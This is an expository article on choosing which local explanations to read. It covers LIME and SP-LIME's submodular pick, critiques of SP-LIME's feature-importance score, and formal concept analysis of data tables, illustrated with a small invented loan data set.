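# Choosing which observations to explain: formal concept analysis and other ways to need fewer local explanations

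## Local explanations and how SP-LIME chooses among them

A machine-learning model takes the features of a case, such as the words of a document or the debts of a loan applicant, and returns an output, usually a class or a probability. Often people can query a model but cannot follow how it reaches its outputs, because its owner keeps the workings secret or because there is too much to read. Such a model is called a black-box model, and examples include a random forest of 1,000 decision trees and any large neural network. Explainable AI is the field that studies how to make the behaviour of these models understandable.

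A local explanation accounts for one prediction, typically by giving each feature a weight. For example, it might show that a model rejected a loan application mostly because of a past default, and that a steady job counted a little in the applicant's favour. A global explanation accounts for how the model behaves over a whole data set. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) describes a drawback of each. The simpler a global explanation is, the less faithful it can be to a complicated model. A local explanation only has to be faithful near one observation (one row of data, such as a patient, a loan application or a document), which is much easier. But the reader can't tell which other observations it applies to, and it may not hold even for a quite similar one.

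One way around this is to read many local explanations and build up a picture of the model from them. But a data set of 10,000 observations has 10,000 local explanations, and nobody will read them all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called the number of explanations a person is willing to read the budget B, and treated the choice of B observations as a problem in its own right. Their solution, SP-LIME, is the starting point for Guided-LIME, a 2020 method that makes part of the choice with formal concept analysis, a mathematical way of finding which attributes occur together in a table. Both methods use LIME to produce the individual explanations.

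### LIME, one prediction at a time

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only to query the black-box model for its outputs. It fits a surrogate model, a simple model that has to imitate the black-box model well only near the observation being explained. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Describe the observation in yes-or-no terms.** For a document, the description records which words are present, even if the classifier itself works on something less readable. For an image, it records patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues call this the interpretable representation. They write x for the original input and x′ for its description, a string of ones and zeros.
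2. **Make perturbed copies.** The procedure keeps a random selection of the ones in x′ and switches the others to zero. The size of the selection is random too. Words disappear from the document, or patches of the image turn grey. In a table, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a switched-off feature takes a reference value or a value drawn from some suitable distribution.
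3. **Query the model.** Each perturbed description z′ corresponds to a real input z, and the black-box model f returns an output f(z) for it.
4. **Weight the copies by proximity.** A copy close to the original counts for more than a distant one. The weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls away.
5. **Fit a short linear model.** The surrogate g adds up one weight for each feature present, and the fit makes its outputs agree with those of f as closely as possible on the weighted copies.

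"As closely as possible" has an exact meaning here, the weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over all the perturbed copies.

In general, LIME minimizes this loss plus a penalty Ω(g) for complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, the penalty is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so the procedure first picks K features with Lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero. It then finds the weights of those K features by least squares, with closer perturbed copies counting more. The reader sees a list of at most K features, each with a positive or negative weight.

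The kernel width can change the explanation even when the observation and the model stay the same. Suppose an application has three attributes: a steady job, a past default and high debt. If distance is measured on the yes-or-no description, the squared distance is the number of attributes removed. With σ = 1, a copy that lacks one attribute gets weight 0.37 and a copy that lacks two gets 0.14. With σ = 2, the weights are 0.78 and 0.61, so the surrogate has to fit the distant copies almost as well as the near ones.

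LIME can reveal that an accurate classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned patterns specific to this archive, which its test accuracy did not reveal.

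The features a black-box model really uses are unknown, so the same team tested whether LIME could find them in models that people can read, namely sparse logistic regressions and decision trees limited to ten features for any one observation. On two sets of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90% of the truly important features on average.

The paper also reports that explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under 3 seconds on a laptop, with 5,000 perturbed copies. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took around 10 minutes. These times are from 2016, without graphics processors or parallel computing, and are now only of historical interest. The number of queries still matters because faster hardware does not reduce it.

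Knab and colleagues sort what researchers have since found wrong with LIME under five headings:

- Locality: the perturbed copies may represent the model's behaviour around the observation poorly.
- Fidelity: the surrogate may fail to reproduce the black-box model, for instance because a linear function is too simple.
- Interpretability: the output may be hard for its readers to use, or may need adapting to a new type of data.
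- Stability: a small change in the input, or just a second run with fresh random copies, can alter the explanation.
- Efficiency: perturbing, querying and fitting take time.

These five problems interact, and fixing one can worsen another. Dozens of variants of LIME address one or more of them, but Knab and colleagues found that about half had no public code and that many papers compared their variant only with plain LIME, so it is hard to tell which variant is best. *Regional Explanations* (2026) attributes some of the trouble to the usual way of perturbing data, which ignores dependence between features. In loan data, this means querying the model on combinations of features that few real applicants have. The paper also describes the kernel width as hardest to set when there are many features. These problems affect any method that selects among LIME explanations, because the selection can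 be no more stable than the weights it uses.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the best-known alternative to LIME, gives each feature its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. This value is the average change in the prediction when the feature is added to a subset of the others, taken over all subsets. Like LIME, SHAP produces one weight per feature, so much of what follows about choosing among explanations applies to it as well.

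### The submodular pick

The "SP" in SP-LIME stands for submodular pick. We can follow it by hand on a small invented data set. Six people apply for a loan, and four yes-or-no attributes describe them: a (has a steady job), b (owns a home), c (has a past default) and d (has high debt). Suppose LIME has explained the model's output for all six. The table gives the absolute value of each weight, with a dash where the applicant lacks the attribute.

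| Application | a: steady job | b: owns home | c: past default | d: high debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.27 | – | 0.30 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.15 | – | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| **Importance I_j** | **1.5** | **0.9** | **1.2** | **0.8** |

Ribeiro and colleagues call the body of the table, with zeros for the dashes, the explanation matrix W. Each row is an observation, each column is a feature, and W_ij is the absolute value of feature j's weight in the explanation of observation i. The signs are dropped because SP-LIME chooses observations based on which features matter, not the direction of their effect.

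Next comes a score for each feature over the whole data set. For text the formula is

I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|).

For a steady job, the column adds up to 2.25, and the square root is 1.5. A feature that helps explain many observations is meant to score higher than one that helps explain few. The square root dampens this difference, so four times the total weight gives only twice the importance.

The value of a set V of chosen observations is then the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

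c(V, W, I) = Σ_j I_j, over every feature j for which some i in V has W_ij > 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues call this coverage. Other papers use the word for other things, such as the share of observations an explanation applies to, so "feature coverage" is less ambiguous. Each feature counts only once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it, which discourages repetition. For example, applications 1 and 2 have identical explanations, so a reader who has seen one learns nothing new from the other.

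Grassal (2018) notes in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, a student seminar report from Heidelberg, that the formula only works if explanations are short. If every explanation gives every feature some tiny weight, any single observation covers every feature. To avoid this, Grassal counts a feature only when its weight exceeds a threshold.

SP-LIME must now find the set of B observations with the highest feature coverage. Trying every combination is infeasible for data sets of ordinary size, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 observations from 1,000. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly. SP-LIME therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the observation that raises feature coverage most, until it has B observations.

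With a budget of two in the loan example, the algorithm first picks application 5, which has the highest value. It covers a, c and d, for 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.5. Application 3 has a value of 3.2, applications 1 and 2 have 2.4 each, application 4 has 2.0 and application 6 has 1.5. The only feature still uncovered is b, home ownership, which is worth 0.9. Applications 1, 2 and 3 all cover it, so they tie for the second pick. If the algorithm breaks the tie by taking the first, it selects applications 5 and 1, which together cover every feature for a total of 4.4.

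Greedy choice can go badly wrong in some problems. Here it cannot go very wrong, because feature coverage is submodular. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, a short tutorial, describes the property as one of diminishing returns: adding an element to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. In symbols, if V is part of V′, then

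c(V ∪ {i}) − c(V) ≥ c(V′ ∪ {i}) − c(V′).

Feature coverage has diminishing returns because a new observation adds only the importance of those of its features that nobody has covered yet, and a larger set leaves fewer of them. Application 1 adds 2.4 on its own but only 0.9 once application 5 has been chosen. The function is also monotone, meaning an extra observation never lowers the total.

These two properties guarantee that the greedy result reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible feature coverage. Let OPT be the coverage of the best set of B observations. At any stage, adding all B of them to what the algorithm has already chosen would bring the total to at least OPT. Because returns diminish, at least one of the B must alone close at least 1/B of the remaining gap to OPT. The algorithm takes the observation with the largest gain, so it closes at least that much.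 After B steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of OPT, which is below 1/e for every B. With a budget of two, the bound rises to 75%, and in the loan example the greedy choice reaches the maximum.

The guarantee covers only the score c. If the importances I_j are poor, c is a poor measure of how good the chosen set is, even though the algorithm comes provably close to the best value of c.

SP-LIME also requires a lot of computation, because its first loop has to run LIME on every candidate observation before it can calculate W and the column totals. At 3 seconds per explanation, 10,000 observations take a little over eight hours. At 10 minutes each, they take 69 days. With 5,000 perturbed copies per explanation, LIME has to query the black-box model 50 million times before anyone can read the selected explanations. SP-LIME therefore reduces the amount of reading but not the computation, whereas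 a person who picked six observations at random would need only six runs of LIME. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* makes a similar criticism of standard methods for combining local explanations of text classifiers over a whole data set. Guided-LIME tries to reduce the computation by narrowing down the candidates before LIME runs.

### Tests with simulated and real users

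Ribeiro and colleagues compared the submodular pick with random picks in three experiments, one with simulated users and two with people.

The simulated users had to choose between two models. The data were product reviews, to which the researchers added ten artificial features. In the training and validation data, each of these appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could improve its accuracy by using it. In the test data it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped. The researchers then trained pairs of 30-tree random forests until they had a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart. A simulated user saw B explanations for each model and distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them. It then counted the predictions that depended on distrusted features and chose the model with fewer.

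Over 800 runs, LIME with the submodular pick found the better model more often than any other combination of explainer and pick. Its advantage over random picks was largest when the user saw few explanations. From the published curves, Grassal estimates that the submodular pick is useful below about 20 explanations. Above that, random picks also do well, as expected, since a large enough random selection will include most of the important features.

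The first experiment with people again used the Christianity and atheism newsgroups. It compared the support vector machine that had learned from words like "Posting" with a classifier of the same type, trained after the researchers had removed many of the features that do not generalize. To find out which was better, they collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups. The original classifier scored higher on the newsgroup test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on the web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone who relied on the ordinary test score would have chosen the wrong one.

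The subjects came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each subject saw six documents, with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each explanation had at most six words. Each combination of explainer and method for picking documents had 100 subjects. With LIME explanations, 89% chose the better classifier when the submodular pick selected the documents, compared with 75% when the documents were picked at random.

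With groups of 100, the sampling error on that difference is about five points, so a gap of 14 points is unlikely to be luck. The gap is smaller than the effect of having explanations at all, since people shown random picks were right three times out of four, while guessing would give 50% and the test score would mislead. The setting also suited the method, because it had two classes and a known fault that showed up in individual words.

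In the second experiment, people improved the worse classifier by deleting words. Each person saw ten explanations, each with ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten people in the first round produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the results, which produced 250 classifiers in the final round. Accuracy on the web pages rose with both random and submodular picks, but rose more with the submodular pick. Grassal puts the average gain after three rounds at about 20%. People removed an average of 200 words with the submodular pick and 157 with random picks. Each round took 3.6 minutes, so three rounds of unskilled work took just under 11 minutes.

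In a third study, the best known of them, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students and professors. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study did not test the pick step, because everyone saw the same ten images and no algorithm had selected them. Ribeiro and colleagues left the pick step for images to future work.

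Results from other papers are mixed. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) tested submodular pick on two tables, the "adult" data set and one on hospital readmissions, with 400 boosted decision trees as the black-box model. For the same precision, explanations chosen by submodular pick applied to a much larger share of the validation data than random ones did. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) measured how spread out the chosen observations were, using the average distance from each to its nearest neighbour among the others. Submodular picks were barely more spread out than random ones in their explanations (0.63 against 0.60) and more clearly so in their model outputs (4.38 against 3.87), but they were closer together in the features themselves (3.20 against 3.75). This last result counts less against SP-LIME because the method tries to vary the features that appear in explanations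 and ignores distances between observations. Still, a user who wants to see a wide variety of cases cannot rely on submodular pick to provide it.

### The objection to the importance score

None of these experiments examined the score I_j by itself. Van der Linden and colleagues did, and found it unreliable.

SP-LIME's formula for feature importance rests on two assumptions. The first is that features with larger weights have more effect on the predictions. This is reasonable within one explanation but less so across several, because the size of a weight also depends on how many features share the explanation and on the output that the surrogate has to reproduce. The second is that features that occur more often have more effect. This is doubtful for text, where words like "the" and "and" occur everywhere and their many tiny weights can add up to a high total. With more than two classes,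 a word can also gain importance from documents of quite different classes, whether or not it helps to tell them apart.

They propose two replacements. The average importance divides the column total by the number of observations in which the feature has a weight:

I_j(average) = Σ_i |W_ij| / (number of i with W_ij ≠ 0).

Averaging removes the advantage of frequent features, but it adds the assumption that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that is decisive for one class but has no effect on the others violates this assumption and gets a low average.

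The homogeneity-weighted importance is meant to deal with that case. It works out how a feature's importance divides among the classes and computes the Shannon entropy H_j of that division, which is low when nearly all of it belongs to one class and high when it is spread evenly. The original score is then scaled down accordingly:

I_j(homogeneity) = (1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)) · I_j,

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any feature. A word that points to one class keeps its full score, and the word with the most even spread drops to zero.

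To compare the three scores, van der Linden and colleagues removed the word with the highest global score from each test document, then the two highest, and so on, and recorded how far the model's probability for its original prediction fell. A good ranking should produce a large fall, most of it early. As a baseline, they removed words at random and averaged the results over five runs. In the first task, a recurrent neural network with 85% accuracy classified sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers removed up to 20 words. In the second, a convolutional network with about 75% accuracy sorted newsgroup posts into 20 subjects, and they removed up to 50 words.

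On both tasks, the original score did only slightly better than random removal. Its curve started no more steeply than the random one, so the words it ranked highest mattered no more to the model than words chosen at random. Both replacements did clearly better, with much steeper starts. The average was slightly ahead on the two-class task and the homogeneity-weighted score was ahead on the 20-class task, which fits the reasoning behind them. When the researchers plotted the top ten words for eight of the newsgroups, the original score's picks included common words and punctuation marks, while the homogeneity-weighted score gave distinct groups of subject words.

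This is good evidence against I_j as a ranking of features, at least for neural networks on text. It is less clear whether it is evidence against SP-LIME's choice of observations. SP-LIME uses the scores only to compute feature coverage, which counts each feature once. An inflated score for "the" makes the algorithm more likely to pick a document whose explanation contains "the", but after that pick the word adds nothing more to coverage. A small K probably helps too, because a common word with a tiny weight seldom ranks among the top six features.

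In the loan table, using the average score changes the ranking but not the pick. A past default rises from second place to first, with 0.72, while a steady job falls to 0.45. Home ownership has 0.27 and high debt 0.21. Most people would find that order more sensible, since a default weighs heavily whenever it occurs. The greedy algorithm still takes application 5 first and then has the same three-way tie for home ownership. Two explanations are enough to cover all four features here, so their relative scores hardly matter. With thousands of words and a budget of six explanations, most features stay uncovered and the scores determine which ones are covered, so a bad score could do real harm.

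Other work also suggests that how local weights are combined matters. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) combines LIME weights into separate importances for each class, and participants in its user study strongly preferred these to other measures of feature importance. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) warn about the global scores that many common tools produce by averaging absolute local weights over the training data, which is close to the average importance above. They consider these scores makeshift because the underlying local methods were never meant to give a global view.

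A direct test would run the submodular pick with each score and compare how much the resulting sets of explanations help people. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their pick only with random choice, and van der Linden and colleagues compared rankings of words and left a user study for later. Trying a different score in SP-LIME would take little work, because SP-LIME already builds the matrix W and only the line that computes I_j has to change.

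## Formal concept analysis of a data table

A method that narrows down the candidates before LIME runs can use only the data table. Formal concept analysis finds every grouping of rows that a table of yes-or-no attributes contains, along with the rules that connect the attributes. The German mathematician Rudolf Wille started the field in the early 1980s. Wille (1982) complained in *Restructuring Lattice Theory* that lattice theory, a branch of algebra about ordered structures, reached many of its results by "elaborate mental gymnastics" and was losing its connections to other subjects. He wanted to tie the theory to something concrete and chose hierarchies of concepts.

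### From a cross table to formal concepts

Ganter, Rudolph and Stumme, in *Explaining Data with Formal Concept Analysis*, define a formal context as a triple (G, M, I). G is a set of objects, M is a set of attributes, and I records which object has which attribute. The letters G and M come from the German words for objects and attributes. If the objects are observations, the six loan applications make a small formal context:

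| Application | a: steady job | b: owns home | c: past default | d: high debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | × | | |
| 2 | × | × | | |
| 3 | × | × | | × |
| 4 | | | × | × |
| 5 | × | | × | × |
| 6 | × | | | |

The method groups applications only by the crosses they share. Applications 1, 2, 3 and 6 all lack a past default, but the method does not use this similarity unless someone adds a column for "no past default".

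Two operations, the derivation operators, go back and forth between the rows and the columns. Both use the same mark, a prime. For a set A of objects and a set B of attributes,

A′ = the attributes that every object in A has,

B′ = the objects that have every attribute in B.

Applying the operation twice to a set of attributes B gives its closure, B″. The first step finds the observations that have all the attributes in B, and the second finds all the attributes those observations share. The closure always contains B and may contain other attributes.

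Applications 1, 2 and 3 have home ownership (b), so {b}′ = {1, 2, 3}. Their attributes are {a, b}, {a, b} and {a, b, d}, and all three share only a and b. So {b}″ = {a, b}, which means that everyone in the table who owns a home also has a steady job.

The set {a, d} represents a steady job and high debt. Applications 3 and 5 have both, so {a, d}′ = {3, 5}. Their attributes are {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}, which share only a and d. The closure of {a, d} is therefore {a, d} itself, and a set that equals its own closure is called closed.

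A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. The object set A is its extent, and the attribute set B is its intent. For example, the pair ({1, 2, 3}, {a, b}) is a formal concept. The pair ({1, 2, 3}, {b}) is not, because it omits attribute a, which all three applications share, and ({1, 2}, {a, b}) is not, because it omits application 3, which has both attributes. With the rows and columns of the cross table suitably reordered, a formal concept is a rectangle full of crosses to which no row or column can be added without including an empty cell.

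Ganter and colleagues warn that a formal concept is much narrower than what people ordinarily mean by a concept. A lender might recognise {a, b} as "settled applicants", but an intent need not correspond to an idea anyone would find useful.

### The nine concepts of the loan table

For a small table, Ganter and colleagues recommend a method that needs only pencil and paper. It starts with a list of each attribute's extent and adds the intersection of any two sets on the list until no new sets appear. It then adds the set of all objects if that set is missing.

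The four attributes have the extents {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. Their intersections add {3, 5}, {3}, {5} and the empty set. With the set of all six applications, that makes nine extents, and applying the derivation operator to each gives its intent. In this case the concepts fit into a grid, where ab is short for {a, b} and each cell gives the intent followed by the extent:

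| | neither c nor d | d | c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **neither a nor b** | {}: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | d: 3, 4, 5 | cd: 4, 5 |
| **a** | a: 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | ad: 3, 5 | acd: 5 |
| **a and b** | ab: 1, 2, 3 | abd: 3 | abcd: none |

The concepts have an order from specific to general:

(A₁, B₁) ≤ (A₂, B₂) exactly when A₁ ⊆ A₂, which is the same as B₂ ⊆ B₁.

Concepts with more attributes contain fewer objects. In the grid, each step right or down leads to a more specific concept. The concept in the bottom right corner requires all four attributes, which no application has.

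The set of all formal concepts with this order is called the concept lattice of the table. It is a lattice because any two concepts have a most general concept below both and a most specific concept above both. The extent of the concept below is the intersection of the two extents. For ab and ad, this intersection contains only application 3, whose concept is abd. The intent of the concept above is the intersection of the two intents, which here is a, with extent {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. This extent includes application 6, which belongs to neither ab nor ad, because the applicant has a steady job.

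An observation usually belongs to several concepts at once, whereas ordinary clustering typically puts it in one group. Application 3, for example, is in six of the nine concepts.

### Implications and association rules

An implication A → B holds in a table if every object that has all the attributes in A also has all those in B. This is true exactly when B is a subset of A″, the closure of A. The closure of {b} is {a, b}, so b → a holds, which means that every home owner in the table has a steady job. The closure of {c} is {c, d}, so c → d holds, and everyone in the table with a past default has high debt.

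An observation violates an implication only if it has every attribute in the premise but lacks at least one in the conclusion. The applicant in application 6 neither owns a home nor has a past default, so the application trivially satisfies both b → a and c → d without being an example of either. Applications 1, 2 and 3 are examples of b → a, and applications 4 and 5 are examples of c → d. The difference between satisfying a rule and being an example of it matters for Guided-LIME, which uses rules of this kind to pick observations. A rule can even hold with no examples. Nobody in the table both owns a home and has a past default, so any implication with {b, c} as its premise holds, whatever its conclusion.

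Four attributes give 16 possible premises and 16 possible conclusions, so there are 256 possible implications. In the loan table, 121 of them hold. Many are trivial, such as a → a, and the rest follow from b → a and c → d. For example, applying both rules gives {b, c} → {a, d}.

Such a short list exists for every finite table. Its name is the canonical base, or Duquenne–Guigues base, after the two mathematicians who found it. The definition uses pseudo-intents. A set P of attributes is a pseudo-intent if

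- P is not closed, and
- P contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-intent inside it.

The base has one implication, P → P″, for each pseudo-intent P, and the conclusion is usually written without the attributes already in P. In the loan table, {b} and {c} are pseudo-intents. The set {b, c} is not closed either, but it fails the second condition because it contains {b} without containing the closure {a, b}. Every other set that is not closed also fails this condition, so the base is b → a and c → d.

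Ganter and colleagues give three properties of this base: all its rules hold, every implication that holds in the table follows from them, and none of them follows from the others. No shorter list has these properties. The base also determines the intents, which are exactly the attribute sets that respect all its rules. Here b → a allows {}, a and ab, and c → d allows {}, d and cd. Combining the two choices gives 3 × 3 = 9 intents, which is why the lattice fits into a grid.

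Implications tolerate no exceptions, and in real data that makes them fragile. Suppose a seventh applicant owns a home but has no steady job. Then b → a no longer holds, although it is still right for three home owners out of four. An association rule has the same form as an implication but may have exceptions, so it comes with two numbers. Its support is the share of all observations that have both the premise and the conclusion. Its confidence is the share of observations with the premise that also have the conclusion:

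support(A → B) = |(A ∪ B)′| / |G|,

confidence(A → B) = |(A ∪ B)′| / |A′|.

In the original six-row table, a → b is an association rule with support 3/6 and confidence 3/5, since three of the five applicants with steady jobs own homes. The reverse rule, b → a, has the same support but a confidence of 1, so it is an implication. High confidence is weak evidence for a rule when support is low. Only two applications support the implication c → d, and in a table of real loans a rule with two examples could easily be due to chance.

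### Turning numbers into yes-or-no attributes

Formal concept analysis requires yes-or-no attributes, but few real tables contain only those. The analyst must first convert ages, incomes and categories into that form, a step known as binarization or, within the field, conceptual scaling. Hanika and Hirth (2023), in *Conceptual Views on Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, call this step an act of interpretation that depends on the analyst's subjective decisions.

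The simplest method is a threshold. Suppose the six applicants owe 5, 8, 22, 30, 41 and 14 thousand dollars, in order of application number. The "high debt" column above then corresponds to any threshold between 14 and 22. Moving the threshold changes the lattice, even though nobody's debt has changed:

| High debt means more than | Applications with d | Concepts | What happens to c → d |
|---|---|---|---|
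| 10 thousand | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 9 | holds |
| 20 thousand | 3, 4, 5 | 9 | holds |
| 25 thousand | 4, 5 | 6 | holds, and so does d → c |
| 35 thousand | 5 | 6 | fails, with confidence 1/2 |

With the threshold at 10 thousand, the nine intents stay the same, but application 6 joins the extents of d and ad. At 25 thousand, high debt and past default apply to the same applicants, so the concepts d, ad and abd disappear. At 35 thousand, the rule that past default implies high debt no longer holds. A reader who sees only the rule cannot tell how much of it comes from the applicants and how much from the threshold.

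An interval scale keeps all the thresholds instead of choosing one. Each value v in the column gives two attributes, "at most v" and "at least v", and the concepts of the column are then its intervals, such as "between 14 and 30 thousand". Hanika and Hirth call this interordinal scaling. It preserves the order of the values but produces many concepts. The six debts produce 22 concepts, 21 intervals and an empty one, where a single threshold produces two. A column with 1,000 different values would produce 500,501. Hanika and Hirth also scaled a well-known practice table whose 14 rows describe the weather on days when people did or did not play tennis. Its four columns have only two or three values each, yet they became 12 yes-or-no attributes with 108 concepts.

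ChiMerge, which Randy Kerber published in 1992, uses class labels to choose the boundaries. It starts by giving every distinct value its own interval. For each pair of neighbouring intervals, it then computes the chi-squared statistic, which is low when the classes occur in similar proportions in both. It merges the pair with the lowest statistic and repeats this until the statistic for every remaining pair is above a chosen limit.

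Suppose the lender rejected applications 4 and 5 and accepted the rest. In order of debt, the outcomes are four acceptances followed by two rejections. Neighbours with the same outcome have a statistic of zero, so they merge first. The remaining boundary, between 22 and 30 thousand, has a statistic of 6, which is above the customary limit of 3.84 for two classes. ChiMerge would therefore set the threshold around 25 thousand and produce the six-concept lattice. Six applications are too few for a proper chi-squared test, but the steps are the same on a large table. To explain a black-box model, an analyst could use the model's outputs as the labels, so that the boundaries fall where its decisions change. Because ChiMerge considers one column at a time, it can miss a boundary that matters only in combination with another column.

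### How large a lattice can get

Every intent is a set of attributes, so a table with n attributes has at most 2ⁿ concepts. The number of rows sets a similar limit, and the smaller of the two applies. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (Ignatov, 2017) gives the maximum as 2 to the power of min(|G|, |M|). A table reaches this maximum if it has as many rows as columns and each row lacks exactly one attribute, a different one for each row, because every set of attributes is then closed. Such a table with 30 rows and 30 columns has more than a billion concepts.

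No efficient method is known for finding out in advance how large a lattice will be. Sergei Kuznetsov proved in 2001 that counting the concepts of a table is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. *On formal concepts of random formal contexts* (Sakurai, 2021) recounts this result and then studies the average case, using random tables built from n items. A fair coin toss decides whether each item is an object or an attribute, and another decides each cell of the table. The average number of concepts is guaranteed to exceed n^(log n), which eventually outgrows any fixed power of n, only when n is above about ten billion. The result therefore shows how the average grows but does not predict how many concepts an ordinary table will have.

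Measured sizes are more useful for that. *Relevant Attributes in Formal Contexts*, by Hanika, Koyda and Stumme (2018), and *Enhancing Actionable Formal Concept Identification with Base-Equivalent Conceptual-Relevance*, by Bobi, Missaoui and Ibrahim (2023), both report them for several tables:

| Table | Rows | Attributes | Concepts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and the social events they attended | 18 | 14 | 63 | Bobi and colleagues |
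| Diseases and medicinal plants | 142 | 108 | 302 | Bobi and colleagues |
| Random coin tosses | 793 | 10 | 911 | Bobi and colleagues |
| Animals in a zoo | 101 | 43 | 4,579 | Hanika and colleagues |
| Wikidata entries | 45,021 | 101 | 21,923 | Hanika and colleagues |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 119 | 238,710 | Hanika and colleagues |

The number of rows does not predict the number of concepts well. The Wikidata table has more than five times as many rows as the mushroom table but less than a tenth of the concepts. A row adds no concept if it duplicates another row or if its attributes are exactly those shared by some group of other rows. The proportion of cells with crosses matters more. In the plant table, 3% of the cells have a cross, and its 108 attributes produce 302 concepts. The random table has crosses in 41% of its cells and 911 of the 1,024 concepts that ten attributes allow. Real data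 tends to have fewer concepts than random data of the same shape because its attributes depend on one another, and each implication between them rules out some intents.

According to Ganter and colleagues, even a carefully drawn lattice diagram becomes hard to read at around 50 concepts. Computers can list far more. Ignatov describes an algorithm, NextClosure, that goes from one concept to the next in time at most proportional to |G|²|M|, so the total work depends mainly on the number of concepts. The canonical base is harder to compute. Ganter and colleagues explain that the standard algorithm also generates all the intents, of which there may be exponentially many, and they knew of no better strategy. A method that needs only a few rules may therefore still have to work through the whole lattice to get them.

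### Making the lattice smaller

The most common remedy is a minimum support. The support of a concept is the share of all objects in its extent, and an analyst keeps only the concepts whose support reaches the minimum. These concepts form the upper part of the lattice, called the iceberg lattice. In the loan table, a minimum support of 1/3 keeps six concepts: {}, a, d, ab, ad and cd. The analyst has fewer concepts to read, and the algorithm has fewer to compute. Adding attributes can never raise the support, so the algorithm can start at the top of the lattice and stop descending wherever the support falls below the minimum.

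Data miners had been solving much the same problem in different terms. They call a set of attributes an itemset, and an itemset is closed if adding any other attribute lowers its support. The closed itemsets of a table are exactly its intents. *Mining Generalized Patterns from Large Databases using Ontologies* (2009) explains that an itemset has the same support as its closure, so the closed itemsets are enough to recover the support of all the others. At a minimum support of 1/3, eight itemsets in the loan table are frequent, but only six of them are closed. The other two are b, which has the same support as ab, and c, which has the same support as cd. The confidence of an association rule is a ratio of two supports, so it can also be computed from the lattice. Later methods that mine closed itemsets from the explanations themselves rely on the same equivalence.

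A minimum support removes rare groups, and a rare group may be the one that most needs an explanation, such as the few applicants whom a model treats oddly. Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2016), in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts*, make the general point that support limits can discard interesting rare concepts. They compare many other ways of scoring a concept, of which stability is one of the best known. It measures how far an intent depends on particular observations:

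stability(A, B) = (number of subsets C of A with C′ = B) / 2^|A|.

Equivalently, suppose we toss a coin for each observation in the extent to decide whether to keep it. Stability is the probability that the remaining observations still have exactly B in common.

Two concepts in the loan table have the same support, 3/6, but very different stability. For ab, with extent {1, 2, 3}, six of the eight subsets have exactly a and b in common, so its stability is 0.75. The exceptions are the empty set and {3}, which also has high debt. For d, with extent {3, 4, 5}, only {3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} have just high debt in common, so its stability is 0.25. If either application 3 or application 4 were missing from the data, d would not be a concept.

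Computing stability exactly is also #P-complete, so analysts estimate it by random sampling or use bounds. One simple bound uses the smallest number of objects lost in moving from a concept to any concept directly below it. For ab this number is two, and for d it is one. Kuznetsov and Makhalova also note that interesting concepts with few objects usually have low stability, so stability does not solve the problem of rare groups.

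There is also little agreement about which concepts to keep. Bobi and colleagues proposed a score based on the attributes that are essential to an intent, and compared it with the version of stability that removes attributes instead of objects. On three tables, the correlation between the two scores was between 0.02 and 0.09. They take this as a sign that their score measures something new, but it also means that two reasonable scores can select almost unrelated sets of concepts. They acknowledge that the field has no clear standard for deciding which is better.

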